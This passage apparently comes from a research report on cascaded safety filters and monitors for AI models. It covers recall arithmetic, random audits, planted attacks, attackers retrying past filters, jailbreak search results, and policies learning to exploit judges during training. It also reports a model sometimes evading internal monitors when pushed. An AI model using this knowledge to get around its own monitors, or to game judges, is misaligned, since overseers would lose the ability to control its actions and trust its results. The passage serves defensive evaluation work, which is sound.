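$$R = R_1 \times R_2$$

If the fast stage has a recall of 0.98 and the judge has a recall of 0.95, the cascade catches 93% of harmful items. If attackers learn to get past the fast stage and its recall drops to 0.70, the cascade catches 66.5%, assuming the judge's recall stays the same. Even a perfect judge would raise that only to 70%.

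Fixed rules can create the same weakness. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of an outside stress test, reports that auto mode blocked 27 of 142 overreaching actions. The published rates imply that 91 of these actions reached the classifier and the other 51 went ahead without a check, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the total. The test used 128 constructed scenarios, so its 81% miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17% on actions from real sessions.

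Developers can lower the fast stage's threshold, but they usually choose it using attacks they already know. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the threshold in their earlier cascade so that it escalated the vast majority of their recorded attacks. A new attack may score much lower than those. Lowering the threshold also increases the compute the cascade needs. When the probe uses almost no compute, the total is almost proportional to the share escalated, so raising that share from 5.5% to 22% would roughly quadruple it.

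Another option is to check all traffic. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using traffic for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost". Full coverage removes the gap between stages, but the monitor can still miss misaligned behaviour. When researchers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

#### Random audits

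If a team reviews only escalated items, it learns about the judge's errors but nothing about the fast stage's misses. A random audit fills this gap by sending some of the unflagged traffic to the slow stage as well. If the share is $a$, the cost becomes

$$c_1 + \big(e + a(1-e)\big)\,c_2$$

With a free probe that escalates 5.5%, auditing 1% of the rest raises the cost by 17%.

Auditing unflagged traffic is difficult because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful and the fast stage's recall has fallen to 0.70. The unflagged traffic then contains 30 harmful requests among about 945,000, and a 1% audit would include 0.3 of them on average. If the audit found none, the fast stage could still have missed as many as 300, so the team would learn almost nothing.

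For a service with 100 million requests, the same audit would include about 30 harmful requests if the fast stage's recall were 0.70 and about two if it were 0.98, which is enough to tell the two recall levels apart. But a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would also wrongly flag about 3,800 harmless requests, and people would have to sort through them.

A team can make better use of an audit by sampling some items more heavily. For example, it might check 20% of items just below the threshold and 0.5% of the others, then count each harmful item found in the first group as 5 items and each one in the second as 200. It should keep sampling items with very low scores, because a successful evasion would give a harmful item a very low score.

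Planting known attacks in the traffic directly measures the fast stage's recall. If the stage escalates 140 of 200 planted attacks, its estimated recall on such attacks is 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.76. Random audits can also reveal attack methods that nobody on the team has thought of, which planted attacks can't. Both recommendations follow from sampling theory, but the published descriptions of these cascades don't include tests of either.

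### Choosing a filter for the pressure it will face

The filter that performs best on a fixed test may not be the best once users, selection procedures or training runs start to exploit its errors. Designers should therefore first identify who or what can adapt to the filter's scores.

#### When the filter only blocks

If nothing is adapting to the filters' verdicts, a test on recent, representative traffic is a reasonable guide to choosing filters. Developers should compare filters at the same false-alarm rate and measure each stage separately, as Anthropic did for auto mode. They can then judge whether the slow stage prevents enough false alarms to justify its extra misses.

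Let $F$ and $M$ be the false-alarm and miss rates, $b$ the share of items that are harmful, and $C$ the cost of each kind of error. Ignoring delay and computing, the slow stage is worth adding to the fast one if

$$(F_{\text{fast}} - F_{\text{both}})(1-b)\,C_{\text{false}} > (M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{fast}})\,b\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

In auto mode, the reasoning stage cut false alarms by 8.1 percentage points and raised misses on real overreaching actions by 10.4 points. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reasoning stage is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 times. This trade-off suits a coding agent whose mistakes users can usually undo, but it might not suit a filter for biological weapons.

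A developer should also raise the fast stage's threshold until it has as few false alarms as the full cascade, and then compare their misses. If the fast stage misses no more than the cascade, the slow stage adds delay and compute without improving accuracy. For a stable set of rules with plenty of labelled examples, a trained classifier may well match the cascade, since written reasoning has helped guards trained for the task little or not at all. The measurements in this advice are well tested, but the cost rule is an inference from decision theory.

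#### When users retry or the system selects

When an attacker can retry, the average miss rate on a fixed test is not enough to judge a filter. Suppose one in every 1,000 variations of a harmful request gets past the filter. A test of 500 variations would find no misses 61% of the time, but an attacker who tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Developers should therefore measure the miss rate after attackers have searched for ways past the filters. They give human or automated attackers a fixed budget and record the share of forbidden tasks for which at least one harmful answer gets through. Repeating this with several budgets shows how quickly the protection weakens as the budget grows. Developers should also check whether a single attack method works across many tasks, because an attacker can reuse it.

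OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards. The best attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI made changes. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found new attacks that worked across cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the judge's reasoning and live verdicts, which real attackers would not have. Blocking every known attack is therefore only weak evidence that the safeguards will withstand a new search.

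The measurement should include how useful the answers are after an attack, because disguising a request can make the policy less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4. One cut its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. OpenAI's best attack barely reduced the policy's capability. With blocking turned off, the policy solved 83.0% of the tasks under attack and 83.6% without the attack.

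Limiting retries helps, but the limit has to be strict. In auto mode, the agent learns why the filter blocked an action and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over. If each dangerous attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. Most agents are not that persistent, and developers can train them to accept a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer in a test that began just after the reviewer had blocked an action.

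The filter should also receive as little text as possible that the policy could use to persuade it. The classifier in auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This removes most of the text that an agent or a malicious web page could use to argue for an action. In a test on a small set of cases, Anthropic found that restoring the removed text made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions.

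A slow judge is most useful against attackers who retry if they can't avoid it by fooling the fast stage. A service could send everything from an account with repeated blocks to the judge. If such accounts produced 1% of traffic, the share of traffic escalated would rise only from 5.5% to about 6.4%. OpenAI does something related for Astra by giving its monitors more context for high-risk users and having the policy refuse more of their requests. The effect of escalating whole accounts is an inference, and attackers could avoid escalation by opening new accounts.

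If the service picks among several answers, it should use a different scorer from the one that blocks them. Otherwise it will partly select for answers that the filter wrongly rates as safe. This advice is inferred from best-of-n experiments with reward models, and it helps only to the extent that the two scorers make different mistakes.

#### When training uses the filter or a close relative

Training can change which errors matter, so neither speed nor accuracy on a fixed test is a safe basis for choosing a filter under optimisation pressure. Liu and colleagues found that judges with similar test accuracy led to very different results when used in training. Wang found that better judges were hacked less severely, but even the best came to accept many more wrong answers.

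A filter can come under optimisation pressure even if its own scores never enter the reward. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in their fixed-data experiments on labels from a larger classifier. If a developer used that classifier as a reward, the policy might learn to exploit errors that the probe had inherited from the classifier. OpenAI tries to avoid such overlap by keeping the policy's biology safety training separate from its classifiers' training, in order "to decorrelate our safeguards". OpenAI reports no test of whether this works, but the precaution is sensible because errors often transfer between judges.

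A developer can check whether the policy has adapted to the filters by comparing each stage's recall on the policy's answers from before and after training, with people labelling all the answers, including those that no filter flagged. If the fast stage's recall has dropped, a better judge won't fix the cascade. If only the judge's recall has dropped, replacing the judge with a less closely related one may help. Earlier experiments with held-out monitors support this kind of comparison, but applying it to each stage of a safety cascade is an inference.

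Recall alone can make useful training look harmful. Suppose a policy gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 dangerous requests and the cascade catches 93% of them, so 2.8 get through. If training cuts the harmful answers to four but recall falls to 63%, only 1.5 get through. The developer should report both recall and the number of harmful answers that get through, because users are safer but the filter offers much less protection if the policy's training fails. The miss rate after search also matters, since attackers may be able to bring back behaviour that ordinary requests rarely trigger.

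Probes need this check even when the reward has nothing to do with safety. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. Further training of the policy can shift those patterns, and a probe that worked on the old version may miss more on the new one even if no one optimised against it.
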